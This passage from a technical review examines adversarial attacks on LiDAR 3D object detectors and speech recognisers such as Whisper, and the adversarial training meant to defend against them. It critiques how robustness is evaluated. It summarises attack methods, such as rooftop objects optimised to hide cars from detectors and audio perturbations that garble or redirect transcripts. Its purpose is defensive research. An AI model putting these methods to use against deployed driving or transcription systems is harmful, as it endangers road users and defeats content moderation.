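These tests were much weaker than SEA. Song and colleagues attacked the trained networks with PGD for 10 and 20 steps and with an older classification attack. They used neither SEA, which had been available for more than two years, nor EroSeg, which was stronger than PGD in their own results. The DeepLabv3 network's mIoU fell from 34.6% at 10 steps to 21.6% at 20, so the attack was still far from converging. The paper also lists what appears to be a step size of 0.001. If the PGD tests used it, 20 steps could move a colour value by at most 0.02 from its starting point, less than the budget of 0.031.

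EroSeg-AT also adds the loss on clean images to the loss on attacked ones, which resembles the mixing that left earlier networks without robustness. Its three-step version scored 18.5% under 20-step PGD with PSPNet on PASCAL VOC. DDC-AT had scored 19.0% in Gu and colleagues' 20-step test, and SEA later reduced DDC-AT's score to zero.

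## LiDAR perception: moved points, added objects and balanced training

Many self-driving cars use LiDAR to sense their surroundings. In *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022) adversarially trained eight LiDAR object detectors. Most scored far higher under attack afterwards, but several scored higher on attacked scans than on clean ones, which suggests a fault in the test. The best-tested defence of a LiDAR detector addresses a narrower threat, an object on the roof of a car.

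### From laser pulses to boxes

A LiDAR sensor sends out laser pulses at fixed angles and times their reflections. Each reflection gives one point in space, and a full sweep gives a point cloud, an unordered list of points. The cloud is dense near the sensor and sparse far away. The sensor that recorded the KITTI street scenes scans 64 lines and has a range of about 120 metres.

A LiDAR detector outputs three-dimensional boxes, each with a centre, a size and a direction. Point-based detectors, such as PointRCNN, work directly on the points. Voxel-based detectors, such as SECOND, divide space into small blocks called voxels, average the points in each block and run a convolutional network on the occupied blocks. PointPillars uses vertical columns instead of blocks. The scores below are mean average precision (mAP) over cars, pedestrians and cyclists.

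### Moving, removing and adding points

Zhang and colleagues used three attacks on KITTI and on Waymo, a larger driving dataset with denser scans:

- **Moving points.** PGD shifts each point by at most 10 cm in a straight line. If the steps have moved a point by 8, 8 and 4 cm along the three axes, it is 12 cm from its origin, so the attack scales the shift down to 6.7, 6.7 and 3.3 cm.
- **Removing points.** The attack deletes the 2% of points with the largest loss gradients, over ten rounds, and recomputes the gradients each time.
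- **Adding points.** On KITTI, the attack copies the 164 points with the largest gradients and moves only the copies, by up to a set distance between 5 cm and 1 m.

*Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes moving, removing and adding points as edits to the detector's digital input. Zhang and colleagues argue that these changes are plausible even without an attacker, because range errors move points, dark surfaces and fog keep pulses from returning, and other cars' sensors add stray points. A real sensor can therefore register each kind of change, but it may not register the particular combination that an attack finds.

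Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, point out that a LiDAR sensor sends out pulses at fixed angles, so it could never produce some point clouds. A point can move along its own ray, but a sideways shift may put it where no pulse goes. Missing points are easier to explain, though an attacker would have to control which ones go missing. Attackers can also add points by firing lasers at the sensor, but Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, note that weather and sensor noise often limit this outside the laboratory.

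On KITTI, moving points lowered detection scores the most. The eight ordinary detectors kept 47% of their clean score on average when the attack moved points, compared with 62.5% when it removed them and 82% when it added them with a limit of 30 cm. PointPillars dropped from 67.2 to 4.9 and PointRCNN from 72.6 to 10.5. Voxel-based detectors seemed much more robust. Voxel-RCNN, for example, dropped only from 74.4 to 59.7.

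### Gradients that mislead the attack

Much of the voxel-based detectors' apparent robustness comes from a weakness in the attack. These detectors average the points in a voxel, so all those points have the same gradient and the attack moves them together. The gradient also doesn't account for points moving into other voxels. SECOND's voxels are 5 cm wide, so any horizontal move of 10 cm takes a point out of its voxel and changes which voxels are occupied.

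Zhang and colleagues found that PGD reduced the voxel-based detector SECOND to 93.8% of its clean score. When they reversed the steps, moving points in the direction that should have lowered the loss, the score fell to 70.8% of its clean value. They then used the reversed attack on voxel-based detectors.

Even that attack was weaker than some transfer attacks, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. Scans altered to fool PointRCNN cut SECOND's score to 49.8% of its original value, and scans altered to fool a segmentation network cut it to 48.1%. Zhang and colleagues accept that their white-box results do not prove voxel-based detectors inherently robust, but they still consider these detectors more robust overall than point-based ones.

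They also tested defences that transform the scan before detection, this time using adaptive attacks. When the scan was rotated by 22.5 degrees, PointPillars kept 59.5% of its score under attack, up from 7.3%. An adaptive attack that computed gradients on the rotated scan reduced this to 7.7%. Flipping, scaling, rounding the coordinates and adding noise also gave no substantial protection against adaptive attacks.

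### Balanced adversarial focal training

Zhang and colleagues wanted adversarial training with less harm to clean performance. Their method, balanced adversarial focal training (BAFT), uses a clean and an attacked version of each scan and gives more weight to whichever has the higher loss. It first turns the two losses into shares that add up to 1:

$$p_{\text{clean}}=\frac{e^{-L_{\text{clean}}}}{e^{-L_{\text{clean}}}+e^{-L_{\text{adv}}}},\qquad p_{\text{adv}}=1-p_{\text{clean}}$$

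A large share means that the version is relatively easy. Each share p then gives a weight, and the training loss is the weighted average:

$$\tilde{w}=-(1-p)^2\log p+0.5,\qquad L_{\text{total}}=\frac{\tilde{w}_{\text{clean}}L_{\text{clean}}+\tilde{w}_{\text{adv}}L_{\text{adv}}}{\tilde{w}_{\text{clean}}+\tilde{w}_{\text{adv}}}$$

If the clean loss is 1 and the attacked loss is 2, the shares are 0.73 and 0.27. The weights are 0.52 and 1.20, so the attacked scan makes up 70% of the average.

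To save time, training used a single-step attack with a limit of 5 cm. The test attack took 40 steps, with a limit of 10 cm. The table gives each detector's clean mAP on KITTI, then its mAP when the attack moved points.

| Detector | Input | Ordinary | Plain adversarial training | BAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | Voxels | 69.6 / 49.3 | 65.6 / 85.0 | 70.4 / 77.3 |
| Voxel-RCNN | Voxels | 74.4 / 59.7 | 73.2 / 69.7 | 76.6 / 78.4 |
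| PDV | Voxels | 75.9 / 46.8 | 71.7 / 87.6 | 74.3 / 76.6 |
| Part-A² | Voxels | 74.9 / 56.2 | 72.7 / 83.3 | 74.1 / 82.1 |
| PV-RCNN | Voxels and points | 71.0 / 35.4 | 73.3 / 60.5 | 75.2 / 67.5 |
| PointPillars | Columns | 67.2 / 4.9 | 64.7 / 47.2 | 65.2 / 44.9 |
| 3DSSD | Points | 71.5 / 13.6 | 69.9 / 34.7 | 71.3 / 31.8 |
| PointRCNN | Points | 72.6 / 10.5 | 70.9 / 38.4 | 72.3 / 35.2 |

Zhang and colleagues' scores for voxel-based detectors under attack are poor evidence of robustness, though the paper presents its results as a remarkable gain. Seven of the sixteen trained detectors did better on attacked scans than on clean ones, and an attack should not improve a detector. All seven are voxel-based, so the reversed steps may be the cause. Reversal worked on the ordinary SECOND with its small voxels, but with 20 cm voxels the reversed attack slightly *raised* the score. Adversarial training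 may have changed the detectors so that the reversed steps helped them too.

The last three rows are more believable. Both kinds of adversarial training raised these detectors' scores under attack by 18 to 42 points, though the scores remained well below those on clean scans. Compared with plain adversarial training, BAFT scored 0.5 to 1.4 points higher on clean scans but 2 to 3 points lower under attack, so it shifts the balance towards clean performance. These figures would need confirming with stronger attacks, because BAFT also mixes clean and attacked data, an approach that left segmentation networks with almost no robustness.

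Adversarial training against added points sometimes harmed detectors. Plain adversarial training cut PointRCNN's clean score from 72.6 to 36.9 and its score under attack from 56.8 to 30.4. BAFT did less damage, with scores of 63.1 and 54.5, but both were still lower than with ordinary training. The same happened with 3DSSD.

Training on scans with points removed worked better for improving ordinary performance. BAFT improved all eight detectors on clean scans, by 0.6 to 4.8 points. It also improved SECOND by about 3 points on scans with missing laser beams.

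### Objects on the roof of a car

Tu and colleagues limited the attacker to an object that a person could build and place on a car's roof to hide the car from the detector. Their method starts from a sphere made of 320 triangles and moves its 162 vertices. No vertex may lie more than 0.7 m from the centre along either horizontal axis, or 0.5 m vertically. The object can shift sideways by up to 10 cm but not up or down, because it would then hover above the car or sink into it.

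A simulator works out where the sensor's pulses would hit the object and adds those points to the scan. The attack then changes the shape to reduce this loss, plus a small penalty for rough surfaces:

$$L_{\text{hide}}=\sum_{\text{boxes}}-\,\text{IoU}\cdot\log(1-s)$$

The sum covers all candidate boxes that overlap the car and have a confidence s above 0.1. IoU is the amount of overlap. A box with an overlap of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9 adds 1.84 to the loss. Cutting its confidence to 0.2 reduces its contribution to 0.18. As with a printed patch, one shape has to work for every car and scene.

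The main target, PIXOR, records only whether each voxel contains a point, which blocks gradients, so Tu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm. In each round, the algorithm keeps the best of 16 candidate shapes and replaces the others by combining pairs of old shapes, choosing more successful shapes more often. On a variant of PIXOR that allows gradients, this search did about as well as a gradient attack.

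They tried two defences. One put a random shape on one car in each training scene. The other was adversarial training that updated the shape once for each detector update and started from a new random shape every 30 steps. The table shows the share of previously detected cars that each object hid, and the average precision for cars in clean scenes. For the furniture and the canoe, the attack could move each corner by at most 3 cm, so the objects remained recognisable.

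| Training of PIXOR | Free shape | Couch | Canoe | Cabinet | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.3% | 68.6% | 59.5% | 54.1% | 74.4 |
| Random shapes | 14.4% | 12.4% | 19.6% | 7.3% | 74.9 |
| Adversarial | 10.8% | 5.6% | 18.7% | 5.3% | 74.0 |

Tu and colleagues optimised a new shape against each defended detector, so the test was adaptive. Training with random shapes, which requires no attack, produced most of the improvement and slightly raised the clean score. Cars with cargo on the roof are rare in the training data, which may be the main reason the ordinary detector did poorly.

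Cheng and colleagues provide some support for this explanation. They re-ran the rooftop attack on five detectors and included an unoptimised sphere as a control. On KITTI, the sphere caused 37% to 67% as much loss in precision as the best optimised shape. In simulated street scenes, it harmed three of the five detectors about as much as the optimised shapes did.

They also found loss functions that made the attack stronger. On PointRCNN, the original attack removed 22% of the average precision and theirs removed 37%, so the defended PIXOR might do worse against an improved attack. They 3D-printed one of their shapes and showed that it worked on a small car in front of a real LiDAR sensor, but they did not train any defences.

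### Point-cloud classifiers

The clearest evidence for adversarial training on point clouds comes from an easier task, classifying a single object from its points. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Robust 3D Point Cloud Recognition Using Self-Supervisions*, used clouds of 1,024 points scaled to fit a cube with sides of 2. The attack could move each coordinate by up to 0.05. It took seven PGD steps during training and 200 during testing, when the steps were computed on the trained network itself.

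On ModelNet40, a set of computer-designed objects in 40 classes, ordinary training gave the classifier DGCNN 91.5% accuracy on clean inputs and 3.2% under attack. Adversarial training changed these to 90.6% and 62.0%. Two other designs, PointNet and a transformer, reached 37.9% and 49.1% under attack.

Sun and colleagues then added self-supervised pre-training, in which a network learns from data without human labels. In their most successful task, a program cuts the cloud into small cubes and shuffles them, and the network predicts which cube each point came from. This raised DGCNN's accuracy under attack to 67.4% and PointNet's to as much as 52.1%. Objects scanned in real rooms remained much harder, though DGCNN's accuracy on them rose from 30.9% to 41.3%. Learning the extra task at the same time as classification did not help consistently.

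They attribute DGCNN's advantage to its use of local groups of points, which they think limits how far a disturbance spreads. Zhang and colleagues found that local information could also be a weakness. When they removed each point's distances from the centre of its column and from the average position of the points in that column, PointPillars kept 64.3% of its score under attack, up from 7.3%. These distances are small, so a shift of a few centimetres can change them a lot.

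*PointCAT* (2022) changes the inner attack, replacing gradient steps with a noise-generating network trained alongside the classifier. *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combines several defences and reports 83.45% accuracy. That figure is an average over various attacks, so it can't be compared with accuracy under one strong attack.

### Training against noise

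*INTACT* (Darabi, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) combines adversarial training with a curriculum that gets harder. A teacher network first learns to classify objects under many kinds of noise, and its gradients show which points matter most. A student network then trains on scans in which another network has removed or disturbed points, guided by the teacher. The share of disturbed points falls from 90% to 50% during training, while the noise gets stronger.

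On KITTI, PointPillars had an average precision of 77.3 for cars on clean scans, 56.1 with half the points missing and 50.9 with random noise added to the coordinates. INTACT raised average precision to 75.8 with missing points and 73.0 with noise. The curriculum without the specially trained teacher reached 68.4 and 67.2.

Although INTACT has the word "adversarial" in its name, Darabi and colleagues tested it only on missing points and random noise, not on attacks computed against the trained detectors. They also report no scores on clean data after training. Results on noise can be a poor predictor of results under attack. For example, Zhang and colleagues tried a data augmentation method that earlier work had found useful for damaged scans. With it, detectors kept an average of 47.9% of their score under the moved-point attack, compared with 47.3% without it.

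### Recent detectors

*Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, July 2026) compared two recent detectors with two older ones, none of which had been adversarially trained. Most of the attacks were designed for LiDAR rather than borrowed from image classification. The table gives the percentage of average precision that each attack removed on nuScenes, another driving dataset. The first figure is for cars and the second for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

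| Detector | Clean mAP | Added points | Removed points | Moved points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars (older, columns) | 35.9 | 85.4 / 36.5 | 25.9 / 17.7 | 10.0 / 23.9 |
| PillarNeSt (recent, columns) | 66.9 | 32.2 / 54.8 | 24.6 / 41.1 | 20.2 / 38.9 |
| CenterPoint (older, voxels) | 58.0 | 3.9 / 21.9 | 15.1 / 31.7 | 65.5 / 85.8 |
| FocalFormer3D (recent, voxels) | 70.5 | 7.8 / 31.8 | 20.6 / 34.8 | 38.9 / 81.5 |

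Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that recent detectors are as vulnerable as their predecessors. The table supports this for pedestrians and riders, but for cars, each recent detector lost much less precision to its worst attack than the older detector of the same type. On Waymo, however, moving points removed almost as much of FocalFormer3D's precision for cars (88.5%) as of the older CenterPoint's (91.0%).

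The results also reverse the earlier ranking of detectors. In the 2022 study, moving points reduced PointPillars' performance to almost nothing but had a limited effect on voxel-based detectors. Here the voxel-based detectors lost the most performance, while PointPillars lost only 10% on cars. The detectors, datasets and attacks differ, but the reversal fits the evidence that the older attack was badly suited to voxels.

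The two studies also disagree about whether denser scans make detectors more robust. Zhang and colleagues found detectors more robust on Waymo than on KITTI and attributed this to Waymo's higher resolution. Chandorkar and colleagues found that moving points lowered the voxel-based detectors' car scores more on Waymo than on the sparser nuScenes, and that nearby objects, which reflect the most pulses, were no less vulnerable to this attack than distant ones. They recommend adding adversarial examples to the training data of future detectors.

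## Speech recognition: from small recognisers to adversarially trained Whisper

Adversarial training seems to protect Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, when the attacker has access only to the original model, but it seems to work less well when attacks are computed on the retrained model. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, tested one of Whisper's smaller versions after four kinds of adversarial training, using an attacker with access only to the original model. PGD raised the original model's word error rate (WER) from 5% to 61%, but the retrained models stayed below 10%. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, computed attacks directly on similar retrained recognisers, and WER rose above 50%.

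### How a recogniser turns sound into text

A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, that trace the sound wave, usually at 16,000 samples per second. Most recognisers first convert it into a spectrogram, a grid that gives the energy in each band of pitch during each short slice of time, or frame. An encoder network turns the grid into features, from which recognisers produce text in one of two common ways, each with its own loss.

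In connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the network gives each frame a probability for every character and for a "blank". To read off the text, the recogniser merges repeated characters and deletes the blanks, so "cc–aa–t" becomes "cat". Many frame sequences *a* give the same text *y*, and the loss adds up their probabilities:

$$L_{\text{CTC}} = -\log \sum_{a\,\to\,y}\;\prod_{t} p_t(a_t)$$

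Suppose a recording has two frames and the correct text is the single letter "a". The sequences "aa", "a–" and "–a", where "–" is the blank, all give this text. If "a" has a probability of 0.6 in the first frame and 0.5 in the second, and the blank has the remaining probability in each, the three sequences have probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss is −log 0.8, or 0.22. An attack that lowers the two probabilities of "a" to 0.2 and 0.1 raises the loss to 1.27.

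Whisper instead has a decoder, which writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token from the encoder's features *h* and the tokens before it, and the loss is a sum of cross-entropies:

$$L_{\text{dec}} = -\sum_{n} \log P(y_n \mid y_1,\dots,y_{n-1},\,h)$$

For either loss, PGD works as it does on images, except that it perturbs audio samples instead of pixel values. The gradient passes back through the spectrogram computation to the samples.

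Whisper and CTC recognisers fail differently. Whisper's decoder is trained with the correct earlier tokens as input, but in use it receives its own output, so one mistake can lead to more. Nafez and colleagues found that Whisper under attack mostly inserted words, either by repeating itself in loops or by writing fluent text unrelated to the recording. For example, it transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a late train as a subtitle credit. CTC recognisers made errors that were more local, such as breaking one word into several fragments.

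CTC output also appears easier to attack than decoder output. Das and Chau (2022), in *Hear No Evil*, trained recognisers with both kinds of output and attacked them for 2,000 steps to make them output chosen sentences. They measured WER against the attacker's sentence, so a lower WER means a more successful attack. WER was 7% for a model with only CTC output and 50% for one with only a decoder. It was 20% when both outputs were weighted equally in training and transcription, and 63% when the model was trained with both but transcribed with the decoder alone. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, also found models with decoders harder to attack, but suspect this is partly because deeper networks obscure their gradients.

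### Garbling a transcript or forcing a sentence

An attacker may only want to garble the transcript, in which case the attack raises the loss of the correct text. A targeted attack aims for a particular sentence and lowers that sentence's loss:

$$\delta_{i+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{\varepsilon}\big(\delta_i - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L(f(x+\delta_i),\,y_{\text{target}}))\big)$$

Here x is the recording, f the recogniser, δ the added noise, α the step size and ε the budget. Evaluating a targeted attack requires two word error rates (WERs). A high WER against what the speaker said means the attack garbled the transcript, and a low WER against the attacker's sentence means it succeeded completely.

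A defence can stop an attacker from forcing a chosen transcript without restoring the correct one. Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, passed attacked recordings through a network that re-synthesised the speech before a recogniser called Espresso transcribed it. The word error rate (WER) against the attacker's sentence rose from 4% to 100%, so the recogniser no longer produced that sentence. WER against the spoken sentence was still 37%, compared with 5% on clean recordings.

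Researchers disagree about which attack goal matters more. Das and Chau consider forcing the recogniser to output a chosen sentence the greater threat, because that sentence could trigger a command. Nafez and colleagues point out that garbling the transcript is enough to evade content moderation, keyword search or compliance monitoring.

Attacks that force a chosen sentence rarely transfer from one recogniser to another. In most of Olivier and Raj's tests, WER against the attacker's sentence stayed above 85% on the second model. The main exception was a pair of wav2vec 2.0 models fine-tuned from the same network, which had been pre-trained on unlabelled speech. Between these two models, the WER fell to 48% in one direction and 61% in the other. Garbling attacks transferred much better between them, with WERs of 80% to 84% against the spoken sentence.

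### How loud the attack may be

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the strength of the speech x with that of the added noise δ:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 20\,\log_{10}\frac{\lVert x\rVert_2}{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}\ \text{decibels (dB)}$$

Every 20 dB of signal-to-noise ratio means a tenfold difference in amplitude. Olivier and Raj treat 20 dB as roughly the lowest ratio at which noise does not disturb understanding, and 30 to 40 dB as the range where noise is roughly imperceptible. Nafez and colleagues tested at 27 dB, where the noise has about 1/500 of the energy of the speech. Listeners may hear it as a faint hiss in the pauses.

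Other studies cap the change to each sample, usually on a scale from −1 to 1. This budget makes the noise easier to hear in quiet recordings than in loud ones. The table gives results from *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) for 100-step PGD on undefended recognisers. PESQ, an automatic speech-quality score with a maximum of about 4.6, is measured here on the attacks against Whisper. The SNR column is a rough calculation for speech with a root-mean-square value of 0.1, assuming the attack changes every sample by the full budget.

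| Budget | SNR | PESQ | WER, Whisper-base | WER, wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 60 dB | 4.63 | 6.75% | 5.77% |
| 0.001 | 40 dB | 4.12 | 38.46% | 10.06% |
| 0.005 | 26 dB | 2.85 | 76.78% | 17.38% |
| 0.01 | 20 dB | 2.16 | 82.09% | 23.23% |
| 0.02 | 14 dB | 1.59 | 95.52% | 34.12% |

Liao and colleagues used a budget of 0.02 for PGD, which is therefore clearly audible in most recordings.

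### Three earlier methods

Adversarial training was first used in speech recognition to cope with ordinary noise. Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition*. They updated the network on a clean batch, altered the batch's spectrogram features with one FGSM step, and updated the network again on the altered batch. On Aurora-4, a test with added noise and different microphones, the average word error rate (WER) fell from 11.05% to 9.49%. The largest drop, from 18.11% to 14.75%, was on recordings with both noise and a different microphone. On the cleanest recordings, WER rose slightly, from 3.21% to 3.51%. On real recordings from buses, cafés and streets, it fell from 30.55% to 28.82%.

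The extra data alone doesn't explain the gain. In a version that also learned from a second network trained on clean speech, FGSM changes lowered WER from 9.70% to 8.50%, while random changes of the same size lowered it only to 9.48%. Sun and colleagues did not test their recognisers against attacks.

In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning*, Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022) started from a good recogniser, with a word error rate (WER) of about 4.5% on LibriSpeech, a widely used collection of English audiobook recordings. Adversarial training from scratch tends not to converge for recognisers, so they fine-tuned the finished model on seven-step PGD attacks with budgets between 0.0001 and 0.02. They also placed a denoising network in front of it, trained to turn attacked recordings back into clean ones.

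A denoiser on its own is a weak defence, because a white-box attacker can compute gradients through the denoiser and the recogniser together. Joshi and colleagues therefore attacked the two as one system during training. They updated both networks in one version and only the denoiser in another. The table gives WERs on 100 recordings at a budget of 0.01, where an attacker with full knowledge of the defence tried to make the recogniser output a chosen sentence. All the defended systems also added a little random noise to each recording.

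| System | Clean | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 500 steps | Against the attacker's sentence, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.5% | 63.6% | 97.8% | 40.7% |
| With a denoiser | 5.0% | 40.6% | 94.1% | 55.4% |
| Fine-tuned recogniser | 4.7% | 40.4% | 68.8% | 91.1% |
| Denoiser and recogniser, both fine-tuned | 5.2% | 12.2% | 62.4% | 97.9% |
| Only the denoiser fine-tuned | 5.6% | 10.3% | 25.4% | 100.1% |

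The last system was by far the best, and the attacker could not make any of the three fine-tuned systems output a chosen sentence at this budget. But seven attack steps were far too few for a fair test. With 500 steps, the WER of the version trained by updating both networks rose from 12% to 62%.

Even the 25.4% may be too low, because these attacks targeted a particular sentence, and one designed only to garble the transcript might have done more damage. At the much larger budget of 0.1, a single-step attack raised the best system's WER to 90%, compared with 65% for a seven-step attack. This is a warning sign of gradient masking, although neither attack was designed to maximise WER.

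Huq, Zhang and Hu (2023), in *MIXPGD*, worked with a much weaker recogniser. It used CTC and had a WER of 28.8% on clean LibriSpeech recordings, more than six times that of Joshi and colleagues' model. Their inner attack raises the sum of two losses:

$$L_{\text{mix}} = L_{\text{CTC}} + L_{\text{OT}}$$

The second term measures how far the predictions for the altered recording have moved from those for the clean one, without using the correct text. It does this with optimal transport, which finds the smallest total change that turns one set of predictions into the other. Huq and colleagues expected the combination to produce stronger attacks than either loss alone.

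Under 100 steps of white-box PGD, WER was 75.6% with ordinary training, 41.0% with PGD training and 35.4% with mixPGD. MixPGD also had a lower WER than PGD training on clean recordings (29.0% compared with 33.2%). The attack added 6.4 points to mixPGD's WER and about 8 points to that of PGD training, so most of mixPGD's advantage under attack comes from its better clean performance.

The budget was only 0.00004. If it applies to samples on the usual scale, it is barely more than one step of 16-bit audio, which is about 0.00003. The actual size of the changes in training is also uncertain, because the published algorithm starts from random noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001, over twice the budget, and includes no step that brings the recording back within the budget.

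The results for feature scattering, a defence included for comparison, justify the use of transfer attacks. Feature scattering's inner attack uses only a loss of the second kind. The model trained with it had a WER of 47.6% under 100 steps of white-box PGD but 58.7% under 50-step attacks transferred from another recogniser, which suggests that misleading gradients weakened the white-box attack.

### Does training on ordinary noise help?

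Mixing background noise into training recordings takes much less computation than adversarial training. Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, tested whether it also helps against attacks. They trained four kinds of recogniser with and without augmentation (background noise, echo and changes of speed), then used up to 3,000 steps of a white-box attack to try to make each one output a chosen sentence. Each cell in the table gives the result without augmentation, then with it. The last column is the average SNR over short stretches of the attacked recording, and a lower value means the attacker needed more noise.

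| Recogniser | WER on noisy speech | Forced the exact sentence | SNR of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 5.4% / 5.1% | 100% / 100% | 18.5 / 18.3 dB |
| Encoder–decoder, first version | 19.5% / 11.5% | 88% / 74% | 9.3 / 6.7 dB |
| Encoder–decoder, second version | 21.1% / 14.4% | 98% / 96% | 19.4 / 15.9 dB |
| Transformer | 19.9% / 18.9% | 100% / 100% | 28.9 / 27.6 dB |

Pizzi and colleagues conclude that noise augmentation improves adversarial robustness and should be routine. The two encoder–decoder models, which also gained most on noisy speech, did become more robust, but only slightly. An attacker could still force the exact target sentence at least 74% of the time.

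Żelasko and colleagues trained two recognisers on recordings with random hiss. They measured word error rate (WER) against the attacker's sentence, so a higher WER means the transcript is further from what the attacker wanted. This WER rose from 5% to 83% on DeepSpeech 2, an older CTC model, but the transcripts were still almost completely wrong. On Espresso it rose only from 4% to 13%. Training on hiss also raised WER on clean recordings, from 10.9% to 13.2% for DeepSpeech 2 and from 4.4% to 5.6% for Espresso.

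Whisper copes unusually well with random noise and unfamiliar recordings, but *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022) showed that white-box attacks still fool it. This is further evidence that robustness to ordinary noise is not enough to protect a speech recogniser from adversarial attacks.

Results from Sun and colleagues and from Nafez and colleagues suggest that adversarial training helps against ordinary noise more than training on noise helps against attacks. Background chatter raised the WER of an ordinary Polish version of Whisper from 9.6% to 12.9%, and that of an adversarially trained version from 12.0% to 13.2%. With telephone-style compression, the adversarially trained version had the lower WER, at 15.6% compared with 17.8%.

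### Whisper under four kinds of adversarial training

Liao and colleagues published their test of Whisper-small in June 2026. They compared the original model with four adversarially trained versions, all based on older ideas from image classification as far as their citations show:

- **Cross-entropy training** is the method of Mądry and colleagues, applied to the decoder's loss.
- **Dynamic margin weighting** appears to come from a 2021 paper by Feng Liu and colleagues, which gives more weight to training examples near the boundary between classes.
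- **Translation-invariant training** takes its name from work by Yinpeng Dong and colleagues in 2019. They devised it as an attack that transfers better between image classifiers, not as a defence.
- **Decoding-trajectory training** has no clear source among the papers cited.

Liao and colleagues do not explain how they adapted these four ideas to speech, so their results are better evidence about adversarial training in general than about how the four differ. The table gives word error rates on 999 LibriSpeech recordings.

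| Attack | Original | Cross-entropy | Decoding trajectory | Dynamic margin | Translation-invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75% | 5.72% | 5.70% | 5.86% | 5.81% |
| PGD | 61.06% | 8.69% | 8.13% | 9.61% | 9.80% |
| PGD with momentum (MI-FGSM) | 77.65% | 16.20% | 16.98% | 16.86% | 16.85% |
| The same, with smoothed gradients (VMI-FGSM) | 78.84% | 30.29% | 30.91% | 34.48% | 39.14% |
| Short sound before the speech | 99.52% | 6.11% | 6.09% | 5.94% | 6.04% |
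| Altered speech features | 75.43% | 71.26% | 67.23% | 70.61% | 70.63% |

Adversarial training raises WER on clean audio by about one point in all four versions, which is roughly a fifth more errors. It lowers WER under PGD from 61% to between 8% and 10%. The short sound that makes the original Whisper transcribe almost nothing has hardly any effect on the trained models.

These low figures come from transfer tests, so they do not measure white-box robustness. Liao and colleagues computed every attack on the original Whisper-small and played the same recordings to the trained versions. Only the first column is a white-box test. In the other columns, the model had been trained to resist attacks, but the attacker had also lost access to its gradients. The second change alone can make a large difference, as it did for Mądry and colleagues' image classifier.

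Plain PGD was weak even for a transfer attack. Momentum keeps an attack moving in directions that worked in earlier steps, and smoothing averages the gradient over nearby points. Both make an attack less dependent on the details of one model. Together they raised the trained models' WER to between 30% and 39%, about four times the WER under plain PGD.

Results in Mandarin were similar. PGD caused a character error rate of 69% on the original model and 15% to 17% on the adversarially trained ones. The error rate on clean speech fell slightly after adversarial training, from 6.3% to between 5.2% and 5.9%. This may only reflect a difference in training data, because the original model was trained on the smaller development set of the Mandarin collection and the adversarially trained ones on its full training set.

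### White-box tests

Liao and colleagues ran no white-box attacks on their trained models. The closest substitute is an October 2026 study by Nafez and colleagues, who adversarially fine-tuned larger recognisers, including Whisper-medium and wav2vec 2.0, on about 30 hours of speech per language.

The study focused mainly on transfer attacks. Many organisations fine-tune a public model and keep the result private, so attackers cannot get its gradients. Attacks computed on the public model still raised the average word error rate (WER) of ordinary fine-tuned models from 16.4% to 92.6%. Using 1,000 hours of fine-tuning data instead of 30 lowered the WER under attack by only four or five percentage points.

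Their standard adversarial fine-tuning uses ten PGD steps on the model in training. An alternative, Base-AFT, computes the attacks on the fixed public model instead, exactly as this attacker would. Their full method, TransferBreaker, computes half of the attacks that way and the other half from a mixture of both models' gradients. It minimises

$$L(f(x),y) + 4\,L(f(x+\delta),y) + \frac{2.5}{d}\,\lVert h(x+\delta) - h_{\text{public}}(x)\rVert_2^2$$

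where h gives the encoder's d features. The last term keeps the features of an attacked recording close to those that the public model computes for the clean one.

The table shows average results for Whisper-medium and wav2vec 2.0 in Polish and Portuguese. The attacks took 50 steps and kept the noise at 27 dB or quieter.

| Fine-tuning | Clean | Attack from the public model | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
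| Ordinary | 13.5% | 91.6% | – |
| Standard adversarial | 18.2% | 40.6% | 57.6% |
| Base-AFT | 16.1% | 24.7% | 65.6% |
| TransferBreaker | 17.0% | 25.9% | 57.8% |

Base-AFT has the lowest WER under transfer attacks and the highest under white-box attacks. Compared with standard adversarial training, TransferBreaker greatly reduces the damage from transfer attacks but is no better under white-box attacks. Low error rates under transfer attacks, such as those of the four Whisper-small models, are therefore weak evidence of white-box robustness.

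Adversarial training still helped. The transferred attack caused a WER of about 92% on the ordinary models, and a white-box attack would presumably do at least as much damage, so a WER of 58% is a considerable improvement. But it is still far too high for a usable transcript, and stronger attacks might raise it further. Nafez and colleagues compared their attack with 1,000-step PGD and a version of AutoAttack adapted to speech, but only as transfer attacks.

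An attacker without access to the private model can achieve part of the strength of a white-box attack by training a copy and attacking that. When Nafez and colleagues applied TransferBreaker to other public recordings and attacked the resulting copy, the private model's WER averaged 45%, compared with 49% when the copy was trained on the same data as the private model.

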